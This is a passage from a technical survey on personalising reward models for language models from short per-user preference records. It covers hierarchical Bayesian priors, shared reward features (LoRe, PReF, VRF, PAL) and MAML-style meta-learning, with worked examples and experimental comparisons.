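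The model had 14 weights per person, which market researchers call part-worths. Each person gave about that many answers, but the answers did not cover all the attributes. For example, a person who compared interest rates with annual fees did not compare rebates with credit lines. No one's own answers were enough to estimate all 14 weights, so the remaining information had to come from the population.

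On average, customers gave a low annual fee a weight of 4.16 and an out-of-state bank a weight of −3.76. The variances across customers were 13.5 and 15.9, and the covariance was 8.1, giving a correlation of 0.55. People who cared more about a low fee tended to mind an out-of-state bank less. Under a normal prior, the estimate of a person's bank weight rises by 8.1/13.5, or 0.6, for each unit their fee weight is above average. If a customer had answered no questions about banks but their fee weight were known to be 5 above average, the estimate would be 3 higher, at −0.76 instead of −3.76.

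However, the fee weight gives only a weak estimate of the bank weight. Knowing the fee weight exactly would reduce the bank weight's standard deviation only from 4.0 to 3.3, so it would still be worth asking about banks directly. The correlation between low interest and the bank's location was weaker still, at 0.18.

A person's known characteristics can also inform the starting estimate. Allenby and Rossi let the population mean depend on age, income and gender. The average weight on low fixed interest was 4.88, and a customer's expected weight was 1.25 lower than that of a customer 50 years younger. But the weights of customers with the same age, income and gender had a standard deviation of about 3, so demographic information improved the starting estimate but individual answers were still needed.

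*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses separate regressions to make the same kind of inference. For each criterion that might matter to a user, a Bayesian linear regression predicts the user's preference from their answers on 14 others. It takes two inputs for each of those 14, whether the user has answered and what the answer was. About 400 regressions need only 12,000 parameters in total. They consistently outperformed a Gaussian mixture, which divides the population into a fixed number of user types.

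Allenby and Rossi draw a similar conclusion from dozens of marketing studies, in which a continuous range of preferences described customers better than a few distinct segments did. The paper they cite for this is one of Allenby's own. A continuous prior allows for a user whose combination of tastes fits no single type.

### Fitting by sampling and by approximation

Estimating a user's weights requires the population mean and covariance, but estimating those requires everybody's weights. Sampling deals with this circularity by alternating between them, starting from rough values:

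1. For each user, draw a set of weights at random, with a probability that depends on how well they explain the user's comparisons and how common they are under the current m and V.
2. Draw a new population mean m, given everybody's current weights.
3. Draw a new covariance matrix V, given the same weights and m.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. After an initial period, the draws behave like a sample from the posterior. The average of a user's draws is the estimate for that user, and the spread of the draws measures the estimate's uncertainty. Because the second and third steps use random draws rather than shrunken averages, they retain the uncertainty about each user and avoid the collapse of t² described above. Allenby and Rossi ran 20,000 rounds for the credit card data, and the draws settled after about 6,000 rounds.

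A slow-moving chain can make an estimate look more precise than it is, because its draws hardly change. Rossi and Allenby therefore recommend testing the sampler on simulated data.

A faster method is the Laplace approximation, in which the developer finds each user's most probable weights with the penalised logistic regression above and treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on them. The width of that distribution is set by the curvature at that point, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The developer then updates m to the average of the users' weights, and V to the spread of those weights plus the average uncertainty about each user. The developer repeats the two steps until m and V stop changing.

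Variational inference instead searches for the simple distribution closest to the posterior by a chosen measure. The search can run alongside neural network training, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

Both methods are least reliable for the shortest records. For example, three identical choices rule out a strong preference in the opposite direction but are compatible with a very strong preference in the direction chosen. The true posterior is therefore lopsided, and a normal approximation can't capture this because it is symmetrical.

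Once the developer has m and V, they can add a new user by holding both fixed and fitting only that user's weights. This is a small calculation even when the population is large.

### Evidence from short questionnaires

In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) tested whether the hierarchical model works with few answers per person by randomly deleting some of each person's responses to a full set of product descriptions. Least squares, the traditional method, needs more responses from each person than there are attributes. The hierarchical model could still estimate individual weights, and how much people differed, when too few responses remained for least squares to work.

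Lenk and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between more people and more questions per person. If everybody answers the same questions, and people differ a lot compared with the noise in their answers, it is better to ask more people fewer questions each. If different groups answer different questions, a larger group can make up for a shorter questionnaire. They assume that the length of the questionnaire doesn't affect how carefully people answer. If long questionnaires make people careless, the case for short ones is stronger.

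However, this trade-off concerns the accuracy of the population description. Recruiting more people improves the prior but adds nothing to any one person's record. In the worked example, a user with four observations has an expected error of 0.5 even when the developer knows the population mean and variance exactly. Only more observations from that user, or information about related preferences, can reduce this error.

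Individual estimates can be imprecise, as in the credit card study, where Allenby and Rossi plot the posterior for one randomly chosen customer. For some attributes, such as low fixed interest, most of the distribution lies away from zero. For others, including a low annual fee, it is centred near zero and wide enough to allow a substantial preference either way. They warn that using only the average of each distribution leads to overconfident predictions, and recommend using all the draws. A chatbot following this advice would average the predicted probability of a choice over many possible versions of the user rather than calculate it for the most likely one.

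The individual estimates were still useful in aggregate. The bank wanted to know whether low interest or a low fee would attract more out-of-state customers. Low interest appealed more on average, by 0.7 units, so complete pooling would have favoured it. But Allenby and Rossi counted people as strong prospects if their combined weight for the incentive and the out-of-state bank exceeded 10. By that measure, 7.5 per cent of the distribution qualified with a low fee and 4.5 per cent with low interest, because the positive covariance between the fee and bank weights produced more extreme totals. The study did not test either prediction against later purchases or held-out choices, so it illustrates a use of the model but does not establish its accuracy.

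### Gaussian processes and recent reward models

Unlike a credit card, a response from a language model doesn't have a short list of attributes. A Gaussian process does not require a score to be a weighted sum of listed attributes. It is a prior over scoring functions, defined by a kernel k that gives the covariance between the scores of any two responses. Responses that are similar under the kernel tend to get similar scores.

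For comparisons, the relevant quantity is the covariance between two differences in score, that of A over B and that of C over D:

k(A, C) − k(A, D) − k(B, C) + k(B, D)

If C resembles A and D resembles B, the kernel's value for the two pairs is positive, so a user who chooses A over B is more likely to choose C over D. Exchanging C and D reverses the sign. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) shows that preference learning with a Gaussian process is equivalent to classifying pairs with this kind of antisymmetric kernel. Methods for Gaussian process classification therefore apply directly to comparisons.

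Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2012) extended this approach to many users in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*. In their model, all users share a set of scoring functions with Gaussian process priors, but each user has their own weights on those functions. One person's comparisons therefore help estimate functions that are also used to model everyone else's preferences.

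Some recent reward models have a similar two-level structure. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) represents each response as a list of numbers and multiplies it by a basis that all users share. Each user's weights on that basis are the sum of a population term, fitted to everybody's pairs, and a deviation, fitted only to that user's pairs. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a single population model, and the difference in accuracy between it and the full model measures how much the deviations contribute.

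Splitting the weights in this way produces shrinkage, and so partial pooling, only if the developer penalises the size of the deviation or gives it a prior centred on zero. Otherwise, a deviation fitted to three comparisons would absorb all the noise in them, and adding it to the population term would give the same result as a separate model. The variance of the prior plays the same role as t², and the developer has to estimate it in the same way.

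*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses an explicit prior. It applies Bayes' rule to the comparisons of a persona (a described type of user) to estimate how much weight the persona gives to each of L reward dimensions. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and a separate temperature parameter controls how closely choices follow the rewards. With normally distributed weights, the overall size of the weights controls this instead, so a user who chooses erratically gets small weights on every dimension.

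The prior in *The Missing Coefficients* is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which gives every dimension the same expected weight, 1/L. An estimate from a short record therefore shrinks toward equal weights. This prevents extreme estimates from three comparisons, but it does not pull the estimate toward other users' average weights unless those users value all the dimensions equally on average. Because the weights cannot be negative, the model cannot represent someone who dislikes what a dimension rewards, whereas the weights in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* can take either sign.

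## Learning shared reward features by collaborative filtering

The hierarchical models above mostly start with predefined features and estimate how much each user values them. Collaborative filtering also learns the features themselves, using data on which users chose which items. Recommender systems used it first, because the qualities that make people like a film are hard to list but can be inferred from a large collection of ratings.

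### The table of users and items

A recommender's data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds that user's rating of that item. Most cells are empty, and the task is to predict the missing ratings.

To predict whether someone will like a film, neighbour methods find people who rated other films similarly and average their ratings of this film, giving closer matches more weight. This requires users to have rated some of the same items, which is less likely when records are short. If each user has rated 20 of 10,000 items at random, two users have 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 items in common on average, and about 96 per cent of pairs have no rated items in common. Real users overlap more because many people rate the same popular items, but two people who both liked a hit film have revealed little about how their tastes differ from everyone else's. When Dong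 and colleagues gave new simulated users the model of their most similar existing user, this method did about as well as complete pooling.

Matrix factorization can do without direct overlap. It describes each item by a few numbers and each user by a weight on each of those numbers. The predicted rating is the sum of the weights multiplied by the item's numbers. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write this as

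P = WR

where P is the full table for N users and M items, W is an N × B table of user weights, and R is a B × M table of item numbers. B is much smaller than N or M. For 1,000 users and 10,000 items, P has 10 million cells, but with B = 8 the two smaller tables contain only 88,000 numbers. Two users who share no items can still help each other's predictions, because other people's ratings link the items that each of them has rated.

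Developers commonly fit the tables by holding the item numbers fixed while fitting each user's weights, then holding the weights fixed while fitting the item numbers, and repeating until neither changes much. The same method works for comparisons if the difference between two cells in a user's row replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Computing the features from text

For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response. A film's column fills up as more people watch it, but a chatbot's response usually has one reader. Almost every response the system needs to score is new, so its column would be empty. The table would also be impossibly large. Bose and colleagues estimate the number of possible items as V^K, where V is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the model's vocabulary and K is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. V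 is at least 32,000 and K is at least 2,048, so no table could have a column for each item.

The way around this is to calculate an item's numbers from its text. A neural network φ takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a short list of scores, the reward features. Every user shares this network. The reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where w_u contains the user's weights. The rewards of PersonalLLM's simulated users have the same form, but here training has to learn the scoring functions as well as the weights. The network can score a response that nobody has seen before, so the empty column is no longer a problem.

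Three groups proposed this design at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model, Bose and colleagues call it LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call it PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

#### Training the features and weights together

At the start the developer knows neither the features nor the weights. Training estimates both by minimising

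Σ −ln σ(w_u · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)])

over everybody's comparisons, where A is the response that user u chose and σ is the logistic function. The data are the same as for complete pooling, except that each comparison needs an anonymous identifier for the person who made it.

Each comparison updates both the individual weights of the person who made it and the shared network. If many people's choices depend on formality, a feature that tracks formality improves the predictions for all of them, so training tends to produce one without anyone having to name it or explain their choices.

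#### Fitting a new user

For a new user, the developer freezes the network and fits only the weights:

1. Run the network on both responses in each of the user's comparisons, and subtract one list of feature scores from the other.
2. Fit the weights to these differences by logistic regression, with the user's choices as the outcomes.
3. Score new responses with the fitted weights.

The second step is a convex problem, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. It also takes little enough computation to run on a user's own device, while the computationally heavy training of φ happens centrally.

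A short record can still produce extreme weights, because with 30 comparisons and 32 features, some set of weights will almost always reproduce all 30 choices. PReF prevents this by penalizing the sum of the squared weights. LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. Barreto and colleagues add no penalty, but they make only about 384 small updates per user, which also limits the weights' growth.

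The population prior in a hierarchical model pulls a new user's weights toward the average user's, but none of these restrictions does. PReF's penalty pulls the weights toward zero, where every response gets the same reward. These methods therefore pool data across users to learn the features, but not to estimate a new user's weights. A developer could do both by calculating the mean and covariance of the training users' weights and using them to penalise a new user's weights for distance from the mean.

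#### How many numbers there are to estimate

Bose and colleagues compute features from embeddings, the lists of 4,096 numbers that a pre-trained reward model uses to represent a prompt and response. In the version they tested, each feature is a weighted sum of those numbers. Learning a separate weighted sum for each user would require 4,096 weights per user.

| For 1,000 users | Separate models | Eight shared features |
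|---|---|---|
| Shared numbers | 0 | 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 |
| Personal numbers | 1,000 × 4,096 = 4,096,000 | 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 |
| Total | 4,096,000 | 40,768 |
| Added by each new user | 4,096 | 8 |

If every user left 20 comparisons, separate models would have about 205 unknowns per comparison, and the shared features would reduce this to two. Two is still a lot, so the developer needs to regularize the shared part as well, for example by stopping training when accuracy on held-out comparisons stops improving.

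### Making the joint training stable

Joint training is harder than fitting a new user because each prediction is a product of two unknowns, the features and the weights. The problem has many local minima, so the result can depend on the random starting values. It also has no unique solution, since doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, replacing φ by Mφ and adjusting the weights by the inverse of M gives the same rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the features or the weights often became very large during training, which later reduced accuracy.

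Shenfeld and colleagues arrange users' choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table. These patterns provide the starting values for the features and weights. Training then improves the fit, with a penalty on the squared weights. To test stability, they trained ten models with different random seeds for each version of the method. Without the decomposition, accuracy varied much more between the ten models, especially for new users. Leaving out the penalty also made the results less stable.

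PReF's initial decomposition requires several people to judge the same pair of responses, which never happens in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants, producing 50 synthetic judgments per prompt. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on the original PRISM records, so learning shared features does not always require this overlap.

Developers should be careful about naming individual features, because the solution is not unique. A penalty on squared weights limits their size, but it is the same for any rotation of the features, so another training run could divide the same preferences into different features. Shenfeld and colleagues analysed the features' principal components, the directions along which scores vary most, and asked GPT-4 to label each component from the responses at its two ends. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely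 matched traits they had given their simulated users.

### What the designs share

PAL, another method for learning from varied preferences, gives each user an ideal point in a space of responses and scores responses higher the closer they are to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of shared prototype points, and only the weights are specific to the user.

An ideal point seems very different from a weighted sum, because it can represent someone who wants a response of medium length and dislikes both shorter and longer ones. The difference is smaller than it looks. If f is a response's position and z is the user's point, the squared distance is

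|f − z|² = |f|² − 2z·f + |z|²

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels out. This leaves a weighted sum with personal weights 2z, plus one extra feature, −|f|², which has the same weight for everyone. A reward-feature model can therefore express the same preferences if its network learns that extra feature. Bose and colleagues similarly show that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point also depends on the prompt, is a special case of their own formula.

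P-RLHF (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) personalises the language model directly. According to Barreto and colleagues, it learns an embedding for each user's identifier and can add a second computed from text about the user. It feeds these to the language model as a soft prompt, a list of learned numbers used in place of written instructions. A new user gets a generic embedding, plus one computed from text if there is any. Two new users without such text therefore get the same responses, whatever they have chosen so far.

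| Method | Shared by all users | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | A language model with one output per feature | One weight per feature, positive or negative |
| LoRe | A map from embeddings to features | One weight per feature, zero or more, adding up to 1 |
| PReF | A network with one output per feature, started by singular value decomposition | One weight per feature, positive or negative, with a penalty on size |
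| PAL | Prototype points and a network that places responses among them | Averaging weights on the prototypes, zero or more, adding up to 1 |
| P-RLHF | A language model and a model of users | An embedding for the user's identifier, and optionally one from text |

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. A user therefore cannot have a negative weight on length, so if some people like long responses and others like short ones, the network needs a feature for each. The fixed total also means that the model cannot represent an erratic user by making every weight small, and can only do so by dividing the weight between features that favour opposite responses. PAL requires a user's ideal point to lie between the prototypes, which is a more serious restriction for unusual people. Someone whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype gets a point that is too moderate,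 however long their record is.

### Many raters or many comparisons

A developer who pays people for comparisons has to decide how many people to recruit. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that bears on this choice. It limits the difference between a model's average loss on the training comparisons and its average loss over the whole population of users. The loss is −ln(p), as before, but capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If m raters supply n comparisons each, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the difference is no more than

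(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V₁ is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V₂ is the variance across raters of their average loss, which is large if the model suits some people much better than others. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the effect of V₁, while adding raters reduces the effect of both.

Suppose V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The developer can afford 2,000 comparisons.

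| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.149 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.014 |

With 20 raters, even an unlimited number of comparisons from each would lower the bound only to 0.148, because 20 people are too few to represent a varied population.

The bound limits how misleading the training loss can be, but it does not guarantee that the loss is low. The bound is lowest when a new rater is drawn at random for every comparison, but learning individual preferences requires repeated choices by the same people. A reasonable compromise is to recruit as many raters as possible while still collecting enough comparisons from each to estimate their weights. Lenk and colleagues' analysis of questionnaires suggested a similar approach.

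A second bound applies to the model that training selects. It includes a term for the variety of models that training could have produced, and personal weights increase that variety. If all users agree, the weights bring no benefit, and the developer may need more data to match the accuracy of complete pooling. Personal weights lower the best achievable loss when users disagree, and this can outweigh the need for extra data.

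### Tests with simulated users

To test these predictions, Barreto and colleagues simulated raters so that they could control how many there were and how much they disagreed. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses, with about 61,000 training examples and 985 test examples. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, including its length, its average sentence length, its proportions of vowels, adjectives and alliterations, and the share of its words that repeat or contradict words in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each property, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. A user always chooses the response with the higher total score across these properties, so the maximum accuracy is 100 per cent.

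Barreto and colleagues took Gemma 1.1, a language model with two billion parameters, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs up to 128 features. The model had no access to the 13 properties. In the standard setting, they trained it on data from 60 raters who liked each property with a probability of 0.7. They then fitted weights for 500 new users drawn from the same population. The table gives the accuracy for those users with 32 learned features.

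| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Complete pooling, which ignores differences between users, reached 62.6 per cent. Barreto and colleagues emphasise that 30 comparisons are enough to replace a generic model with a personal one, and the later gains are small. For sparse records, the top of the table matters more. With five comparisons or fewer, the personal model was less accurate than complete pooling, so it would have been the worse choice for a typical Chatbot Arena visitor, with 2.7 votes. A population prior should prevent this by keeping the estimates from very short records close to the average user's weights.

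The other results agreed with the theory. Accuracy for new users rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100. Complete pooling got worse as users disagreed more, while the reward-feature model hardly changed if it had at least 32 features. When the raters came from a different population than the new users, both models lost accuracy, but complete pooling lost much more.

Better predictions also led to better choices of response. Two larger Gemma models generated 40 responses in total for each test prompt. The pooled reward model and the personal one, which was fitted to 30 comparisons, each selected the response it scored highest. The simulated users preferred the personal model's selection more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

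#### Alternatives given ten comparisons

Barreto and colleagues also tested several ways to use ten comparisons from a new user. Training the pooled model first and then refitting only its final layer for each person scored 62.9 per cent, practically the same as complete pooling. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between people cannot capture how people differ. That is plausible, since information about a property that half the users like and half dislike does not help a pooled model predict their choices. The reward-feature model's advantage may also come partly from having fewer weights to fit, 32 compared with 1,024 in the final layer.

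Networks with nonlinear final stages did worse, at 52 to 55 per cent, and reached only 56 to 57 per cent with 100 comparisons.

The last alternative was to put the ten comparisons in a prompt and ask a language model to predict the next choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o both did about as well as chance. Both models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the result is poor evidence about what current models can do. The simulated tastes were also odd, such as a liking for vowels, which few readers would guess from ten examples. In a smaller test, Barreto and colleagues simulated a user who cared only about helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4. Gemini was right 63.4 per cent of the time without examples and 62.0 per cent with ten. It could predict this user's choices because it already favoured helpful responses, and the user's record did not help.

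None of the users in these experiments was a person. In a further experiment, publicly available reward models stood in for users, with 50 comparisons for fitting, and the reward-feature model matched or beat complete pooling in most cases. Those reward models had learned from human preferences, but each one represents an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues also kept only the examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, which are the cases where personal weights can help most.

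### Carrying uncertainty about the weights

The methods so far produce a single set of weights for each user and don't indicate how reliable those weights are. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (VRF) uses a network shared by all users instead of fitting each user separately, and represents each user as a probability distribution.

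The network converts each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over a space of preferences. A comparison that carries little information about the user should get a wide distribution. VRF then combines the distributions, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. In one dimension, suppose that two comparisons each give a mean of 1 with a variance of 1, and a third gives a mean of −2 with a variance of 4. The precisions are 1, 1 and 0.25, so the combined mean is (1 + 1 − 0.5)/2.25 = 0.67 and the combined variance is 1/2.25 = 0.44.

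Each reward feature also has a distribution in the same space. VRF measures each one's distance from the user's distribution, including the difference in width, and gives nearby features more weight. As in LoRe, the weights are positive and add up to 1. Because everyone's comparisons train the network and the feature distributions, a new user's weights reflect what similar records implied about other people's preferences. This comes closer to a population prior than fitting each user alone does.

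Finally, VRF makes less confident predictions when the features a user values disagree about a pair. Let μ be the weighted average of the features' score differences and v their weighted variance. VRF replaces the usual difference in reward with

μ / √(1 + πv/8)

Suppose a user weights two features equally, and one favours response A by 3 while the other favours B by 1. Then μ is 1 and v is 4, and the predicted probability of choosing A falls from 73 to 65 per cent. If all the weight were on one feature that favoured A by 1, v would be zero and the prediction would stay at 73 per cent.

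This calculation covers only part of the uncertainty about a user. The variance v depends on how the weights are spread, so someone who definitely values two features equally is treated as cautiously as someone whose tastes are unknown. The combined variance of the user's distribution depends only on the variances of the separate comparisons, so it always falls as the record grows, even if the comparisons contradict each other. In the example above, changing the third mean from −2 to 1 would leave the combined variance at 0.44. A sampled posterior from a hierarchical model reflects such contradictions better, but it takes much longer to calculate.

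VRF did reduce calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction is right. Compared with complete pooling, it lowered the error from 0.084 to 0.027 on PRISM, and from 0.135 to 0.076 on Reddit TL;DR with 100 training comparisons per user. With 150 comparisons per user, VRF's error was slightly higher, at 0.122 against 0.116 for complete pooling. These results don't show whether LoRe or PReF would have been equally well calibrated.

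VRF also estimates a new user's weights quickly, taking 0.6 milliseconds once a language model has processed the comparisons. Methods that fit each user separately take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, the totals are about 10 minutes for VRF and about 23 to 32 hours for the other methods.

### How much the shared features add

Two papers tested these methods on the same datasets and got different results. The table shows accuracy for new users. The PersonalLLM users are the most varied simulated population, with nine comparisons each. The TL;DR users are 20 real annotators, with 50 comparisons each.

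| Method | PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, VRF paper | TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | TL;DR, VRF paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 86.4% | 90.5% | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 88.6% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| PReF | not tested | 81.1% | not tested | not shown |
| VRF | not tested | 95.1% | not tested | 62.4% |

LoRe beat complete pooling on PersonalLLM by about 7 points in Bose and colleagues' experiments but lost by 2 in the later ones. The main difference is probably the underlying model. Bose and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and trained only a final layer, for both LoRe and the pooled model. The later experiments trained all of a small language model, which raised the accuracy of complete pooling and left less room for improvement. The results differ more on PRISM, where LoRe scored 71 per cent in one paper and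 about 60 in the other.

PReF's result shows how the joint training can fail. It was right 94.4 per cent of the time for users whose records it had trained on, but only 81.1 per cent for new users. Its features fitted the training users well but weren't much use for anyone else. Of the six trained methods, it ranked second for training users and last for new ones, so a developer who tested only on training users would have missed the problem.

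High scores on PersonalLLM are also easier to get than they look. Both papers built each comparison from a user's highest- and lowest-scoring response out of eight, so most of the choices are obvious. The way the users are simulated also guarantees that they fit these methods' assumptions. On TL;DR, where the users are real, each paper's own method did best, but it improved on complete pooling by only about 2 points.

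Shenfeld and colleagues ran the only test described here in which people judged responses written for them. They learned PReF's features from simulated users with two traits each, such as a liking for concise or formal responses. Then 28 volunteers each made 30 choices. The researchers used the first 15 to estimate each volunteer's weights. The other 15 were between a GPT-4o response and a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

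This shows that features learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the study did not include a version adapted to the average volunteer. For instance, if most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, making the same adjustment for everyone could have produced some of the gain.

### Choosing the number of features

A model with too few features cannot represent how users differ. If it has too many, a short record is not enough to estimate a user's weights, and training may find features that suit only one or two raters. In the extreme case, with as many features as raters, each rater can have their own feature, and the result is a set of separate models that don't help predict a new user's preferences.

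The best number of features varied across experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues, who gave each new user 40 comparisons on the augmented PRISM data, found little benefit beyond six features. VRF, tested with 4 to 20 features, did best with eight on PersonalLLM and TL;DR and twelve on PRISM. Barreto and colleagues needed at least 32 to handle strong disagreement, even though only 13 properties determined the choices. Their learned features probably did not correspond neatly to those properties, and their simulated users differed on all 13 independently, which real people are unlikely to do.

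Shenfeld and colleagues suggest a shortcut for choosing the number of features when several people have judged the same pairs. The singular values of the table of choices measure how much each additional pattern contributes. In their data, these values levelled off at about the same number of features as the accuracy did. Without such overlap, the developer can try several numbers of features and compare the accuracy for unseen users. The test records should be as short as those of real users, because forty comparisons per person may support more features than five can.

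A population prior makes the choice of features less critical. If users hardly differ in how they value a feature, the prior keeps each new user's weight on it close to the average, so including it does little harm.

### Preferences that no shared feature expresses

Shared features can represent a user who combines common preferences in an unusual way, but they may not capture tastes that depend on something the features leave out.

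Barreto and colleagues' experiment had 60 raters and 8,192 possible users, and about 95 per cent of the new users had a combination of likes and dislikes that no rater had. The model still predicted their choices with 77 per cent accuracy after 30 comparisons, because the raters together had provided evidence about every property.

A user may also have a preference that the features don't capture. Suppose a user wants responses that cite sources, but the network learned no feature for this because hardly anyone in the training data cared about it. In the user's comparisons, the responses with sources also happen to be longer, so logistic regression, which can use only the learned features, gives this user a high weight on length. The chatbot then writes longer responses without sources. More comparisons make the weight on length more precise but don't improve the responses, whereas errors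 from shrinkage fade as a user's record grows.

Training minimises the total loss, so it tends to leave out rare preferences. A feature that matters to one user in a thousand can improve only a thousandth of the predictions, so with eight features available, training will use them for differences that affect more people. This may have happened to the eighth PersonalLLM user in Dong and colleagues' study. A separate model predicted that user's choices much better than a model with a shared part did.

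The same limit applies to preferences that depend on the prompt. A user's weights are the same for every prompt, so the model needs a feature that combines length with the type of question to represent someone who wants brief answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions. The network can learn such a feature because its input includes the prompt, but only if enough other people share the preference.

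A developer who knows which feature is missing can add it by hand. Barreto and colleagues point out that this is easy when the reward is a weighted sum, and suggest adding measures such as safety and factuality. A count of cited sources would also work. The new feature gets its own weight for each user, and the learned features can stay as they are. Finding out which feature is missing is harder. One sign is that the model predicts a user's choices badly even though the user has a long record and reliably makes the same choices when asked again.

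## Training a model to adapt from a few examples

Shared reward features can fit the training users well but new users badly, as PReF's did on PersonalLLM. Ordinary training improves predictions for the training users, but it doesn't include adapting the model to a user from a few comparisons, which is needed for each new user. Meta-learning includes this step in training. The developer repeatedly picks a training user, adapts the model to a few of that user's comparisons, and adjusts the shared parameters so that the adapted model better predicts the user's other comparisons.

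### Each user as a task

Meta-learning treats each user as a separate task and splits that user's record into two sets. The model adapts to the comparisons in the support set, and the developer then tests it on those in the query set. The two sets must not overlap, because a model can fit three support comparisons perfectly without learning anything that helps it predict a fourth.

Cai and colleagues put 10 per cent of each training record in the support set and 90 per cent in the query set. For a Reddit TL;DR annotator with 100 pairs, that means 10 for adapting the model and 90 for judging the adapted model. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) draw a new support set each time training returns to a user. A user with ten comparisons can supply 210 different support sets of four, which add variety but no new evidence because they all come from the same ten choices.

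### The two loops of MAML

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, developed for image recognition, regression and simulated control tasks. It learns a starting point θ for the model's parameters, chosen so that one or a few training steps on a new task are enough. Each round has an inner loop, which adapts the model to individual users, and an outer loop, which improves the starting point:

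1. Pick a small batch of users.
2. For each user i, start from θ and take a step that reduces the loss on the support set: θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). Here ∇ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and α is the step size.
3. Calculate each adapted model's loss on that user's query set.
4. Change θ to reduce the sum of the query losses: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ), where β is a second step size.

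Suppose the model has a single weight, on length, that starts at 0.2, and the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit of length. One user chose the longer response in both a support and a query comparison, and another chose the shorter response in both. The loss is still −ln(p), and α is 1.

| | User who chose longer responses | User who chose shorter responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after the inner step | 0.65 | −0.35 |
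| Probability of the query choice, before adapting | 55% | 45% |
| Probability of the query choice, after adapting | 66% | 59% |
| Slope of the query loss at the adapted weight | −0.343 | 0.413 |
| Slope with respect to the starting weight | −0.258 | 0.311 |

The values in the last row are smaller than those in the row above because a small increase in the starting weight raises the adapted weight by only 0.752 times as much. The two slopes add up to 0.053, so with β = 0.1 the starting weight moves from 0.2 to 0.195.

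The factor of 0.752 comes from differentiating through the inner step, which requires second derivatives and an extra pass through the network. Finn and colleagues also tested a first-order version that omits this factor and needs less computation. Without the factor, the slopes in the example would sum to 0.070 instead of 0.053.

The starting weight hardly moves because the two users have opposite preferences. The outer loop has a larger effect on shared features, if the developer trains those too. In a pooled model, both users have the same weight of 0.2. The first user's choice pushes the scores of long and short responses further apart, with a slope of 0.090, and the second user's choice pushes them closer together, with a slope of 0.110, so the two nearly cancel out. After adaptation, the users' weights have opposite signs, and both query choices push the scores further apart, with slopes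 of 0.223 and 0.145. Meta-learning can therefore develop a feature on which users disagree, as training features and weights jointly does.

### The starting point as a population prior

A model adapted with only one or two gradient steps stays close to its starting point. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant et al., 2018) shows that this has the same effect as a population prior. The starting point acts as the prior's mean, and stopping early shrinks each user's estimate toward it. Learning that starting point in the outer loop is then roughly equivalent to estimating the population mean from all users' records.

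For linear regression with squared error, the correspondence is exact. A fixed number of steps from θ gives the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on θ. The prior's covariance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the data. In a neural network, the steps still imply a prior, but it has no simple formula, and the result may not be the most probable estimate overall.

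The dependence on the data matters when records differ in length. Return to the simplest case, with n noisy observations of one quantity, and take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors. After k steps, the weight on the user's own average is

1 − (1 − αn)ᵏ

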